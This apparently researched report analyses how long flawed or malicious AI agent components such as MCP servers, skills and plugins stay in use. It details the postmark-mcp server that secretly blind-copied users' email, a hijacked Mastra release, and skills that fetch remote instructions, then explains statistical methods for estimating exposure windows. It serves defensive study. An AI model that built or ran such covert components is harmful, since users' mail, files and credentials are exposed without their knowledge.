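# How long flawed or malicious AI agent tools stay in use before they are found and removed

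## Agent components and the stages of an exposure window

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as reading files, running commands or sending email. The model produces only text, so other software carries out these actions, and much of that software comes from people the user has never met. An agent component is any separately supplied part that an agent uses to act: a tool server, a skill, a plugin, or a package that one of these depends on.

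Some agent components are flawed, with mistakes that an attacker can exploit, and others are malicious, designed to harm their users. The damage from either kind depends on how long it stays in use. The exposure window of a flawed or malicious version runs from its first use until the last affected copy is fixed or removed.

### How components reach an agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is a shared interface between AI applications and outside software. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that connecting M applications to N tools used to take up to M × N separate integrations, whereas with MCP each application and each tool implements the protocol once. An MCP server is a program that offers tools through this protocol. It gives the application a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description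 and typed parameters. The model calls a tool by filling in its parameters.

A user installs a local server by adding a few lines to a settings file. The example in the Model Context Protocol project's own guide makes the desktop application start the server at every launch through npx, which fetches a package from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript code, and runs it. The example includes a flag that confirms the installation in advance, and it doesn't specify a package version. The server runs with the permissions of the user's account, so it can do anything to the user's files that the user can. The application asks for approval before each action, but that approval covers only the model's request to the server, not what the server's code does after receiving it.

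A remote MCP server runs on its operator's machines, not the user's computer. The user connects by entering a web address and, if the service requires it, signing in. The operator receives whatever the agent sends and can use whatever access the user granted. Anthropic recommends remote servers for internet services and local installation for work on local files or sensitive data.

A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Li and colleagues describe how an agent loads one. At startup, the agent reads the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede any conversation. When a request seems to match a description, the model reads that skill's full instructions. If these call for a script, the agent runs it and sees only the output, not the source code. According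 to *skills registry threat models* (2026), every installed skill also inherits all the permissions the user has approved for a session, such as shell commands, file edits and network access. A skill's access also depends on the host. The same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, unless the user turns on isolation.

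A plugin bundles other components, so installing one in Claude Code can add skills, further agents, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set points), along with any other plugins it requires. Kapner (2026), in *Securing Claude Code plug-ins*, points out that this gives a stranger's code full access to the terminal, local files and environment variables, where developers often keep passwords and keys. Kapner adds that the marketplace has no central vetting, code signing or sandbox. Some agents can also search a skills registry and install what they find as an ordinary tool call, so a person does not always choose what is installed.

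### How an installed component changes

A careful user may read a component before installing it. That reading goes out of date quickly.

Automatic updates are the most familiar reason. Anthropic turns them on by default for plugins from most of its official marketplaces and leaves them off for third-party ones. Programs that load skills are often laxer. *Skills registry threat models* describes how many of them reinstall every skill at the next launch without asking, even if the new version needs a password or key that the old one did not. Most skill formats also use git repositories for distribution, where the "version" tends to be whatever is on the main branch at the moment of download. Li and colleagues add that the user's approval is tied to the skill's identity rather than its content, so it still applies after an attacker alters the skill.

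A component can also change when a package it depends on changes. In June 2026 an attacker used a compromised publisher's account to publish altered versions of Mastra, a framework for building agents. Microsoft (2026) found that mastra 1.13.1 had a new dependency on easy-day-js, set to version 1.11.21 or any compatible later release. npm therefore fetched 1.11.22, the release that contained the payload.

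Users of a remote server have nothing to update, because the operator changes the service for everyone at once. MCProspero's *RFC 001* (2026), by a small operator of such a server, reports that most client applications ignore the protocol's notice of changed tools and keep using old definitions. It also reports that rewording a tool's description changes how the model uses the tool, even when the parameters stay the same. The RFC dates from March, and the Agentic AI Foundation has since published a major revision of the protocol, dated 28 July 2026, so clients may now behave better. Changes to the code behind the tools take effect even if a client keeps the old definitions.

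Finally, some skills direct the agent to fetch further instructions from a web address each time they run. Whoever controls the address can change those instructions without releasing a new version, so investigators have no publication date to look up. Li and colleagues cite a survey of 142,836 published skills, of which 17,822 referred to untrusted outside sources of instructions. Those 17,822 skills had 6.7 million installations in total.

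### Unintended flaws and malicious components

An unintended flaw is a mistake in a component built in good faith that an attacker could exploit, such as a file tool that fails to check which folder a request points to. A malicious component is one that somebody made or altered to harm its users. Flaws appear to be much more common. Li and colleagues report an audit that found at least one vulnerability in about 11,000 of 42,447 skills (26.1%), while a large malicious campaign in February 2026 involved at least 1,184 skills. The comparison is rough because the counts come from different collections and the audit's categories include data exfiltration, which may be deliberate.

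The timing differs between flawed and malicious tools because their developers want different things. A developer who introduces a flaw by accident does not know about it and, once told, will usually want to fix it. A private report makes sense in this case because it gives the developer time to prepare a corrected version before attackers learn where to look. Although the exposure window is already open, nobody is harmed until an attacker finds and uses the flaw, and many flaws may never be exploited.

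Malicious code can do harm the first time it runs, whereas an unnoticed flaw may do none. A malicious mail tool left in use for ten days can expose ten days of mail. The author of malicious code already knows about it and wants to hide it, so a private report to the author mainly gives them a chance to conceal the evidence. The registry and the users need to know. Users often have no corrected version to switch to, unless the attacker hijacked a legitimate component with clean earlier releases.

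### The dates and the intervals between them

A full record of one bad version would contain nine dates.

| Date | What happens | Interval until the next date |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | The flaw or malicious code enters the component | Release lag |
| Publication | Users can obtain the affected version | Uptake lag |
| First deployment | The first user runs it | Time to exploitation |
| First exploitation | An attacker first gains something from it | Detection lag |
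| Discovery | A defender first recognises the flaw or the malice | Reporting lag |
| Private report | The finder tells the maintainer or the registry | Embargo |
| Public disclosure | Users can learn of the problem | Response lag |
| Fix or takedown | A corrected version appears, or the registry copy goes | Clean-up tail |
| Remediation | The owner of each copy updates or removes it | None |

Real cases don't always follow this order. A researcher may well find a flaw before any attacker does, in which case exploitation comes after discovery or never happens. Maintainers commonly release a fix on or before the day of public disclosure, which makes the response lag zero or negative. For a malicious component, first deployment and first exploitation may be minutes apart, and the finder may skip the private report.

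Unlike the other rows, the last holds one date per copy. Suppose a registry publishes a malicious version at time P and takes it down at time T. The registry-side window has a single length, T − P, but each copy i has its own user-side window, from its installation at aᵢ to its removal at rᵢ. The version's exposure window runs from the earliest aᵢ to the latest rᵢ. Summing rᵢ − aᵢ over all copies gives the total exposure in install-days.

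Registry-side and user-side windows can differ greatly. In a hypothetical case, a version appears on day 0 and leaves the registry on day 8. One office installs it on day 1 and removes it on day 9. A second installs it on day 7 and removes it on day 10. A forgotten build server installs it on day 2 and runs it until day 200. The registry-side window is 8 days, the user-side windows are 8, 3 and 198 days, and the exposure window is 199 days. The build server accounts for 198 of the 209 install-days, and a faster takedown would have prevented that installation only if the registry had acted before day 2.

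Takedown therefore stops new installations from that registry but leaves existing copies in place. Even uninstalling a skill may not close a user-side window, because the skill can write instructions into files that the agent reads at every startup, and those instructions remain after the skill is removed. All users of a remote server share one running service, so the operator's repair protects everybody at once. However, delisting the server from a registry does not protect users who already have its address.

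### The postmark-mcp case

Postmark is a service that sends email for other companies' software. It offered an MCP server on GitHub but, according to Postmark, had not published it on npm. In September 2025 a developer with the username phanpak published a copy of the code on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. Publishing there requires only an account and one command, according to Semgrep's *So the first malicious MCP server has been found on npm* (2025). Koi, the security company that exposed the package, counted fifteen versions that worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line, which sent a blind copy of every outgoing email to an address at the developer's domain.

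Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* (2025) reproduces the code of version 1.0.18, which shows how a user could have approved every message without noticing the blind copy. The sending tool's parameters cover the recipient, subject, text and a few optional extras, but not the blind-copy address. The server added that address after the model had made its request, then returned an ordinary success message. The code also reports its version to client applications as 1.0.0, so an administrator who checked the version numbers of running servers this way would have missed the malicious ones.

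The Hacker News (2025) dates the release of version 1.0.16 to 17 September. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of vulnerable and malicious packages, lists 1.0.16 as the first affected version and gives no fixed version.

| Date | What the public record contains |
|---|---|
| Introduction | Unknown; no later than 17 September 2025 |
| Publication | 17 September |
| First deployment | Unknown |
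| First exploitation | Unknown |
| Discovery | Unknown; between 17 and 25 September |
| Private report | Unknown; Koi contacted the developer and npm but gave no dates |
| Public disclosure | 25 September (Koi's report); the OSV entry followed on 26 September |
| Takedown | No later than 25 September, when Snyk found the package gone |
| Remediation of each copy | Unknown |

The registry-side window thus lasted eight days at most, ending when the developer deleted the package after Koi got in touch. The package had been on npm for only two days when it turned malicious, based on Snyk's date of 15 September for version 1.0.0. Koi's report warns of tools that stay legitimate for months first.

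The discovery date is missing, so it is unclear whether the delay came from detection or from the steps that followed, and the two call for different remedies. Koi wrote that its detection system caught the change "the moment" 1.0.16 introduced it. If that means 17 September, detection was nearly instant and the eight days were spent on investigation, contact and publication. If a researcher recognised the change as malicious only on 24 September, better detection could have saved most of a week.

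Database dates need similar care. Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025), a separate advisory, lists "Introduced: 26 Sep 2025", which is the day the advisory was published and nine days after the malicious release. Using that date as the start of the exposure window would place the start after the package had left npm.

Koi stressed that installed copies kept running and forwarding mail after the package was deleted from npm. Nobody has published the date when the last copy stopped. Statisticians would call these user-side windows censored because observation ended before they did, so only a minimum length is known.

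The number of copies in use is also unclear. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week and The Hacker News a total of 1,643, which are roughly consistent for a package that existed for ten days or less. Koi assumed that 20% of the weekly downloads were in active use and treated these as 300 organisations. Assuming 10 to 50 emails a day from each, it estimated that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen daily. Koi described this as guesswork, and download counts do not measure users. npm explained in *numeric precision matters* (2014) that the registry counts every successful transfer of a package file, including transfers to build servers, mirrors and robots that download everything for analysis. A mirror fetches each version once, so a burst of releases raises the total. Postmark-mcp went through as many as eighteen versions in about three days. If there were eighteen, fifty automated downloaders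 that fetched every version would account for 900 downloads, more than half the total.

That total also includes downloads of the harmless versions. But it leaves out reinstallations from a local cache, and a company can copy one download to many machines. ReversingLabs noted that the genuine project on GitHub had one watch and two stars, which suggests low demand, though people who found the package through npm may never have visited GitHub. The number of copies that forwarded mail could be in the hundreds or close to zero. Because neither that number nor the removal dates are known, nobody can calculate the install-days.

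## Estimating the length of the window from incomplete records

Many bad components leave a record like postmark-mcp's, with a firm publication date, a rough takedown date and little in between. An investigator can still estimate how long such components last. The investigator has to establish the dates first, because an error in them affects every later calculation, and then account for cases that have not ended, followed by cases that never entered the data.

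### Dating each stage

The best date is one recorded automatically, at the time, by the system where the event took place. A registry's upload time for a version is better evidence than a blog post about it. For dating a company's exposure, the company's own install log is better than either.

| Stage | Record to look for first | Common problem |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Code history, traced back from the fix | Developers can rewrite its dates |
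| Publication | The registry's upload time for that version | It may vanish along with the component |
| First deployment | Install logs, lockfiles, settings files | They cover one organisation only |
| Discovery and private report | The finder's own timeline | Finders often leave it out |
| Public disclosure | The earliest dated public report | Databases may give the date of their own entry |
| Fix | The upload time of the corrected version | The repair may sit in the code for weeks before release |
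| Takedown | Archived pages or repeated crawls | They give an interval, not a day |
| Remediation | An inventory of each machine | Outsiders have no access to it |

A lockfile is a package manager's list of the exact version of every package it installed. If developers keep it under version control, its history shows when a project moved to a bad version. Many local MCP servers have no lockfile. A settings file that starts a server through npx without naming a version can show when the server was added, but not when the bad release arrived. To date the release, the investigator has to combine the settings file with the registry's upload times and whatever remains in the computer's package cache.

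Introduction is usually the hardest stage to date. Most projects keep their code in Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with two dates. *The Sound of Silence* (2020) explains that the author date is when someone first made the commit, and the commit date is when a developer applied it to a particular repository. Rewriting the history can change the commit date. *Estimating Patch Propagation Times across (Blockchain) Forks* (2022) describes how this commonly happens when a developer "rebases" a copied project. Rebasing re-applies a series of commits with new timestamps, which erases the evidence of when an earlier patch arrived. Skills also spread by copying between repositories, so their dates are open to the same error. Neither date shows when the developer pushed the change to a public server, which is when users could get it.

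To find the commit that introduced a flaw, researchers usually work backwards from the fix. The standard method, SZZ, finds which commit last changed the lines that the fix deleted. It doesn't work if the fix only adds lines, such as a missing safety check. In *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a version that follows the variables a fix affects instead of the deleted lines alone. They tested it on C and C++ projects with hand-labelled flaws. On the text editor Vim, its F1 scores, which penalise both misses and false alarms, were 75.6% for identifying the exact commit and 94.7% for identifying the affected versions. Identifying versions is easier because one release often contains many commits. It is also more useful here, since users of a packaged component cannot install a flaw before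 its release.

Most investigators skip this work and take the starting version from an advisory. According to OSV.dev's *Properties of a High Quality OSV Record*, a good entry defines the version that introduced the problem and preferably the version that fixed it. The entry's timestamps show when it was published, modified or withdrawn, so the investigator still has to look up when the affected version was released. Sometimes the starting version is only a placeholder. In the advisory format used for the programming language Go, an introduced version of "0" means the flaw has existed since the "beginning of time".

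That placeholder is correct for a package that was malicious from its first release, but for an unintended flaw it often means that nobody checked which version introduced it. Qi and colleagues compared their hand-labelled starting points with the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and found that 85% of the NVD entries in a set of recent cases began too early. The largest error was 9,765 days, nearly 27 years. They attribute the errors to descriptions and patches that usually identify only the fixed version, which leads cautious analysts to mark everything before it as affected. The NVD accepted all 16 corrections that the researchers submitted. This caution does little harm to a user deciding whether to upgrade, but it can add decades to an estimate of the exposure window.

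Incomplete records can also make the window look too short. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of cryptographic libraries, found many entries that listed only one affected version. The study excluded software whose entries consistently listed every version ever released, whereas an earlier study had taken the phrase "version X and earlier" at face value. Automatic tracing can also underestimate the window. Two of the tools that Qi and colleagues tested tended to choose commits too close to the fix.

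If an advisory marks all earlier versions as affected, the flaw may have entered in any release from the first to the last one before the fix. Testing the middle release in that range halves it. Six such tests are enough for 64 releases, provided that the flaw stayed in place once it had entered.

Sources may also contradict each other, or themselves. *PackageIntel* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) dates both the upload and the first public report of colorwed, a malicious package on PyPI, the main public registry for Python code, to 23 December 2022. But it also lists security companies' reports from 24 November and 15 December. Nobody can report a package before it exists, so at least one date is wrong. An upload on 23 November would fit the other dates.

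Their own system settles conflicts between sources by a vote that takes account of popularity and recency. This seems a poor rule for dates, because popular sites copy from one another and the newest article is the furthest from the event. It is safer to first reject any date that puts events in an impossible order. Among the remaining dates, an automatic record should outrank a written account, and a first-hand account should outrank a repeated one. For public disclosure, the earliest dated report sets the date, as in the lifetime studies in *Original Sin of npm* (Robinson, Ikram and colleagues, 2026) and *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026). If two dates still remain, the record should keep both as the ends of a range.

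Uncertain dates also need ranges. He, Patel and Wang (2026), in *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities*, collected 24 published MCP flaws, many dated only by year. Their software converted each of these dates to 1 January, so 14 of the 24 flaws appeared to date from January 2025. The researchers marked the imprecise dates and warned readers about the artefact. Windows calculated from the dates alone could be wrong by up to a year.

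If a window started between s₁ and s₂ and ended between e₁ and e₂, its length lies between e₁ − s₂ (or zero, if that is negative) and e₂ − s₁. The length is uncertain even when both calendar dates are known. A package that appeared on the 17th and disappeared on the 18th may have been available for anywhere from a minute to almost 48 hours. This uncertainty matters for malicious packages that a registry removes within a day.

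Takedown ranges are often much wider. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) confirmed 627 malicious skills in a copy of ClawHub, the public skills registry for the OpenClaw agent, made on 20 April 2026. By 15 July, 86 days later, 604 of them were no longer identifiable in the registry, and each could have disappeared at any point in between. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (Charniga, Park and colleagues, 2024) advises against assuming the midpoint of such a range, because this can bias the result. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate the time from infection to symptoms. For postmark-mcp, a midpoint of four days would be wrong if detection came immediately or at the end of the range.

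Saving evidence early is useful because sources can disappear during a study. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) followed ClawHub from March to July 2026. During that time, the public repository of skill files became inaccessible and the registry stopped supplying the text of users' comments.

### Cases that have not ended

In an invented example, an investigator follows eight flawed MCP servers, each from the day its flaw was released. Five receive a fix, after 1, 2, 8, 22 and 60 days. The other three are still unfixed when observation stops after 40, 90 and 120 days, so their times are censored.

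The median of the five ended cases is 8 days. That is too short, because each of the three open cases has already lasted longer than four of the five that ended. Counting the open cases as if they ended on the last day of observation raises the median to 31 days, but this treats their minimum lengths as final. Reporting the two groups separately, as Shi and colleagues do, is honest but gives two averages (18.6 and 83.3 days for these cases), neither of which is the average window.

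The Kaplan-Meier estimate, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, uses each open case for as long as anyone observed it. D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues (2021), in *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*, explain it as a chain of conditional probabilities. To last beyond day 8, a case must survive day 1, then survive day 2 given that it survived day 1, and so on. In symbols, the estimated share of cases that last beyond time t is

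S(t) = ∏ (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ),

where the product covers every time tᵢ up to t at which a case ended, dᵢ is the number that ended then, and nᵢ is the number still open and under observation just before.

| Day | Open and observed (n) | Ended (d) | Share surviving this step | Share surviving so far, S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.875 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.750 |
| 8 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.625 |
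| 22 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.500 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 | 2/3 | 0.333 |

On day 40, observation of one open case stops. The survival share does not drop, because no case ended, but the number of cases under observation falls from four to three, so the ending on day 60 counts as one out of three.

The survival median is 22 days, the time at which S(t) first falls to 50%. The curve then stays at exactly 50% until day 60, and some statistical software would report the middle of that flat stretch, 41 days, so a report should state which convention it uses. If fewer than half of the cases have ended, the curve may never reach 50%. There is then no median, and the share of cases still open after 30 or 90 days is more useful.

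Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate. Greenwood's formula, the usual way to calculate the uncertainty, gives a standard error of 18 percentage points for the estimate that 50% of tools are still in use at day 22, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 15% to 85%. The 95% interval for the median, derived from the same formula, starts at 2 days and has no upper limit.

D'Arrigo and colleagues list three assumptions behind the method, and software records can violate all of them. The first is that censoring is unrelated to how long a case would have lasted. This fails when investigators lose track of a server because its developer abandoned it and made the repository private, since such cases tend to stay unfixed. The second is that early and late cases have the same chance of lasting a given time, which is untrue if the registry introduced a new scanner partway through.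 Separate curves for the periods before and after the change would help. The third is that the end dates are exact. Where only a range of dates is known, methods designed for interval-censored data should replace the simple table.

A cruder method assumes that every open case has the same chance of ending each day, however old it is. The mean stay is then the total observed time divided by the number of ended cases. The eight servers were observed for a total of 1 + 2 + 8 + 22 + 60 + 40 + 90 + 120 = 343 days, and five cases ended, so the estimated mean is 343/5, or about 69 days. Under a constant rate, the median is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) times the mean, or about 48 days, which is more than double the Kaplan-Meier figure.

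The gap arises because the fix rate in these data is far from constant. In the first eight days, three servers received a fix over 51 server-days of observation, or one per 17 server-days. After that, two received a fix over 292 server-days, or one per 146.

The rate at which flawed or malicious tools are found and removed probably changes over time. A scanner that inspects uploads catches some malicious skills within hours, but those it misses may stay until a user complains. Public disclosure can suddenly raise the rate at which developers fix a flaw. When a registry closes an attacker's account, dozens of windows may end in the same minute. Assuming a constant rate is more reasonable over a short period in which little changes, such as the months between two audits, and an investigator can estimate a separate rate for each period.

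One advantage of the crude method is that it gives an answer even when very few cases have ended. If none has ended, the formula fails, but the observation time still gives a lower limit on the average stay. With 343 total days of observation and no endings, the average stay would exceed about 114 days (a third of the total) with 95% confidence, again assuming a constant rate.

### Cases that never enter the data

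Methods for handling censoring work only on known cases. They cannot include a flaw that nobody has discovered, because it appears in no dataset.

Detection tools cannot establish how many cases are missing from the records. The detector in *From Instructions to Exploits* found, on average, 95.2% of the malicious skills in a test set, but earlier researchers had already identified those skills. In a more demanding test by Xiong and Zhang, two reviewers judged 180 ClawHub skills by hand, without seeing the results of the registry's three scanners. Their judgements implied that about 24% of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved human attention. This shows that a clean result from all three scanners is weak evidence of safety, but it does not give a count of missed malware, because a skill can deserve attention without being malicious and the sample represents a pool of only 276 skills.

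Missing cases usually make the estimated window too short, since the components that nobody has found are often the hardest to detect. Missing cases can also make the estimate too long, because crawls miss malicious skills that their authors upload and delete between two crawls, and these have very short windows. One partial remedy is to keep a copy of everything published in a given month and scan it again a year later with better tools, so that late discoveries enter the dataset with their real starting dates.

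The registries' short history also limits these estimates. As of early December 2026, no MCP server can have been in use for much more than 24 months, and no skill in Anthropic's format for more than about 14. On npm, Robinson and colleagues found a median of nearly five years between the first affected release and the fix. Flaws in agent components could last as long, but the records don't yet go back far enough to show it.

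In a hypothetical registry, half of the flaws are found after one month and half after 24 months, so the true average is 12.5 months. A year after the registry opens, only the first half of these flaws can have been found, so the recorded average is one month. Analysts can't add the remaining flaws as censored cases because nobody knows they exist, a problem statisticians call right truncation.

Waiting two years solves the problem only if the registry is not growing. If releases double every three months, the flaws found slowly in any given month come from releases 23 months older than those found quickly, when the registry was about 200 times smaller. Quick discoveries then outnumber slow ones by about 200 to one, even though half of all flaws are found slowly. Such growth is realistic, since ClawHub nearly doubled in 91 days in the spring of 2026, from 33,399 listings to 65,175.

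Charniga and colleagues report that early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the average time from infection to symptoms appeared to be 3.49 days, but rose to 4.69 days after correction for truncation. In a fast-growing epidemic with long delays, the uncorrected average can be too low by as much as half. They recommend grouping cases by when they began, following each group forward and correcting for delays too long to have been observed yet. For components, this means grouping by month of publication. A separate correction exists for data grouped by month of discovery, but applying both overcorrects.

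A dataset that begins with a snapshot, a list of what is in the registry on one day, overstates the average stay because long-lived skills are more likely to be on the list. Suppose that each day brings one malicious skill that lasts a day and one that lasts 100 days. The average stay is 50.5 days. On any given day, the registry contains one short-lived skill and 100 long-lived ones, so the average total stay of the skills on the list is 99 days. The Kaplan-Meier method can correct for this if each skill is counted as at risk of removal only from the age at which observation began. A skill that was already 30 days old at the first crawl should be left out of the count for days 1 to 30, because it would not be on the list if it had been removed during that time.

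Counting components also gives great weight to attackers who publish in bulk. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, attributed 54.1% of their 157 confirmed malicious skills to one actor. In *From Instructions to Exploits*, two publishers, with 354 and 198 skills, account for 88% of the 627.

All 552 skills from the two biggest publishers had left ClawHub by July, so the 23 malicious skills that remained were among the other 75. Over the whole dataset, 96% of the malicious skills had gone. Without the two biggest publishers, the figure is 52 out of 75, or 69%. Both figures belong in a report, because the first describes what happened to a typical malicious skill and the second is a better guide to what happens when a new attacker appears. The margin of error also needs care, because 552 skills from two accounts are closer to two independent observations than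 to 552. A common solution is to recalculate the estimate many times from random selections of publishers rather than skills.

### Working back from a snapshot

Sometimes the only available figures are how many bad components are live and how many arrive each month. In a registry where both stay steady, these are enough to give an average stay:

average stay = number live ÷ arrivals per month.

Suppose λ components arrive in a registry each month and stay W months on average. Over a long period of T months, they spend a total of λ × T × W component-months there. If L are live at any moment, the same total is L × T, so L = λ × W and W = L/λ. With 60 live malicious skills and 20 new ones a month, the average stay is three months. This result, known in queueing theory as Little's law, holds even if the rate of removal varies.

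Dividing the number of malicious skills in a registry by the number that arrive each month gives a reliable estimate of how long they stay only if those numbers are steady. Suppose every malicious skill stays exactly three months and monthly arrivals double from 20 to 40 to 80. The registry then contains 140 malicious skills, and dividing by the latest month's 80 gives 1.75 months, which is too short. If arrivals instead fall from 80 to 40 to 20, the registry again contains 140, but dividing by 20 gives seven months, which is too long.

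ClawHub's figures show the same failure on a large scale. They cover all skills, most of them presumably harmless, but the arithmetic is the same. Of the 65,175 listings in June, 34,144 were added after the March reference point, or about 11,400 a month, so the formula gives an average stay of 5.7 months. Between 22 June and 14 July, after the boom had passed, about 4,500 new listings appeared, or about 6,200 a month. At that rate the formula gives more than ten months, although the actual lifetime of a skill may not have changed.

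In a growing registry, departures are a better guide than arrivals. Of the June listings, 1,601 were gone by July, a rate of about 2,200 a month. Dividing 65,175 by that rate gives roughly 29 months. An investigator who lacks a list of departures can calculate them as arrivals minus the growth in the total. This estimate assumes a constant rate of removal and extrapolates from 22 days to a period longer than the skill format has existed. It also misses skills that were added and removed between the two crawls, which is a serious gap for malicious skills if registries remove many of them quickly. Still, the simple formula's result was too low by a factor of nearly three, even after growth had slowed.

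### Install-days

Install-days add up the time each copy stayed affected, so unlike the length of a window, they take into account how many people were affected. Ten copies that stay affected for three days each and one copy that stays affected for 30 days both come to 30 install-days. An organisation with a daily inventory can get the same total by counting the affected copies each day and adding the counts.

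Total install-days equal the number of copies multiplied by their mean stay, not their median stay. In the earlier example of a forgotten build server, three copies stayed for 8, 3 and 198 days, a total of 209 install-days. Multiplying the median by three would give only 24.

The mean is hard to estimate because nobody knows how long the open cases will last. If the eight invented cases were copies of one component, the 343 observed days would be a minimum for their total install-days. The area under the Kaplan-Meier curve gives the average stay within the first 120 days, which is 54 days per copy, or about 433 install-days for all eight. Assuming a constant removal rate extends the estimate past day 120 and gives a total of about 549. The difference between 433 and 549 comes entirely from the assumption about what happens after observation stops.

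For a public component, the number of copies is usually the least reliable figure. ClawHub publishes install and download counts, but neither measures the number of users. Xiong and Zhang left the install count out of their analysis because it misses some installations. Download counts have the problems already described for npm, and the pattern on ClawHub suggests substantial automated traffic there too. The less popular half of its listings averaged about 360 downloads each, yet 78% of all listings had neither a star nor a comment. Crawlers are a more plausible explanation than hundreds of silent users for every obscure skill, although the counts alone cannot prove it.

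Both counters are cumulative, so they do not fall when somebody uninstalls a skill. People can also download new copies after the takedown date. Guo and colleagues found downloads of colorwed from external PyPI mirrors as late as October 2023, long after PyPI had removed the package.

A sensible estimate is a range with its assumptions stated. For example, if a malicious version has 1,000 recorded downloads, between 5% and 50% of them became working copies, and the average copy stayed installed for between 10 and 60 days, the total is between 500 and 30,000 install-days. The high end is 60 times the low end because the number of copies is uncertain by a factor of ten and the average time installed by a factor of six. A company estimating its own exposure can remove the larger factor by counting the copies on its own machines.

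## How long unintended flaws last

The best long-run figures come from npm, which supplies many of the packages that agent components depend on. Flaws in npm packages typically last for years. The records for MCP servers cover a much shorter period, and most begin at public disclosure, so they leave out the time before anyone noticed the flaw.

### Packages on npm

Robinson and colleagues took 1,077,946 npm packages, about a quarter of the registry, and looked up the known vulnerabilities in everything those packages depended on. They found 1,515. The median time from the first vulnerable release to publication in a vulnerability database was about 71 months. The median time to a fix was about 59 months, or 4 years and 11 months. (The paper's abstract gives this as an average, but it is the median of a Kaplan-Meier curve.)

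Maintainers released a fix before publication for 83% of the vulnerabilities and afterwards for 10%, and 7% still had none. In the median case, the fix came 19 days before publication. This can be consistent with the 12-month gap between the medians of 59 and 71 months, because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference. Both figures could be right if many flaws reached the databases within weeks of their fix and others got an entry only years after they were quietly fixed.

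Severity made almost no difference to these times, which suggests that most of the five years passed before anyone noticed the flaws. Maintainers who knew about them would presumably have fixed the critical ones first.

The medians may be somewhat too long for npm as a whole. A flaw entered the study only if some package in the sample still depended on an affected version, which favours flaws present in many releases. The starting dates also come from advisories, which tend to put them too early. But the medians exclude undiscovered flaws, which could be older still.

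These figures cannot be extended to the code of MCP servers or skills, because MCP is only two years old and Anthropic's skill format is little more than one. If flaws in MCP servers lasted as long as those on npm, with a median of 59 months, and were fixed at a constant rate, developers would have fixed only about a quarter of the flaws in the first servers after 24 months. Every flaw fixed so far would have lasted less than two years. Recorded times would therefore be short at this stage whether flaws in MCP servers last for months or for years.

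The true figure could be higher or lower than npm's. Many flaws in MCP servers are simple mistakes that a scanner can detect, and scanners are much better than they were when most of the npm flaws went unnoticed. But many of the servers are one person's side project, and some of those developers have already stopped maintaining them.

The npm figures do apply to the packages inside an agent component. A server published last week can include a package with a five-year-old flaw, but the server's own exposure window starts only when someone first runs it. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) gives similar results for packages used by projects built on language models. The median time from a vulnerability's introduction to its disclosure was 56.2 months. Maintainers fixed 68.9% of the vulnerabilities before disclosure and 28% afterwards, with a median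 fix time of 25 days.

### MCP servers after disclosure

As of February 2026, Shi and colleagues had collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 open-source MCP servers. About half were command injections, which let an attacker run commands of their choice on the server. Developers changed the code to fix some of the flaws, on average 37.3 days after the earliest public report. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days when data collection ended.

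The paper's breakdown of developers' reactions shows how many cases belong in each group. Developers fixed 33 flaws as a high priority and 8 as a low priority, which makes 41. In another 9 cases they replied but fixed nothing, and in 3 they never replied, which leaves 12 open. Assuming a constant rate of fixing, the average time to a fix is:

(41 × 37.3 + 12 × 92.3) / 41 = (1,529 + 1,108) / 41 ≈ 64 days.

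The estimated average time to fix a flaw, 64 days, is 70% longer than the average for fixed cases alone. With only 41 fixes, the 95% interval runs from about 48 to 90 days. The estimate assumes a constant fix rate, which fits the data reasonably well. If every case had been observed for 92 days, that rate would leave 24% of the flaws open, and the actual share is 23%.

Even the 64-day average may be too low, because Shi and colleagues found that 4 of the 41 repaired flaws were still exploitable. One example is Markdownify, a server that converts web pages to plain text. An attacker could direct it to addresses inside a private network. The developer added a check for private addresses, but a user soon pointed out that it was easy to get around. If only the 37 effective repairs count as ending a flaw, the average rises to at least 71 days.

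A partial fix can also be mistaken for a complete one for some time. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) describes a case in PraisonAI, a framework for building agents. Its developers added a safety check at two places where the software loads tools but missed a third, which later received its own vulnerability number. A record that ends the exposure period at the first fix would be wrong for anyone exposed through the third place.

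The sample probably favours well-maintained projects. Some of the flaws came from the issue pages of 100 servers that the researchers had picked by popularity, and someone had registered most of the others in the National Vulnerability Database. Flaws in servers that nobody watches may take longer to fix.

These figures cover only the time after disclosure. Nobody seems to have measured how long flaws in MCP servers exist before anyone discovers them, and the dates needed to measure this are often missing. Of the 24 MCP vulnerabilities in the dataset that He and colleagues published in November 2026, 20 have only a year as their disclosure date. The researchers consider the period since MCP's release too short to draw conclusions about how long vulnerabilities last.

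The missing dates may also have created a false trend. He et al. describe 7 cases in January 2026 as a burst, but their software changed every date that gave only a year to 1 January of that year. The 20 such dates must therefore all fall in January 2025 or January 2026. January 2025 has only 14 cases, so at least 6 of the 7 cases in January 2026 have no known month.

### Servers that disappear

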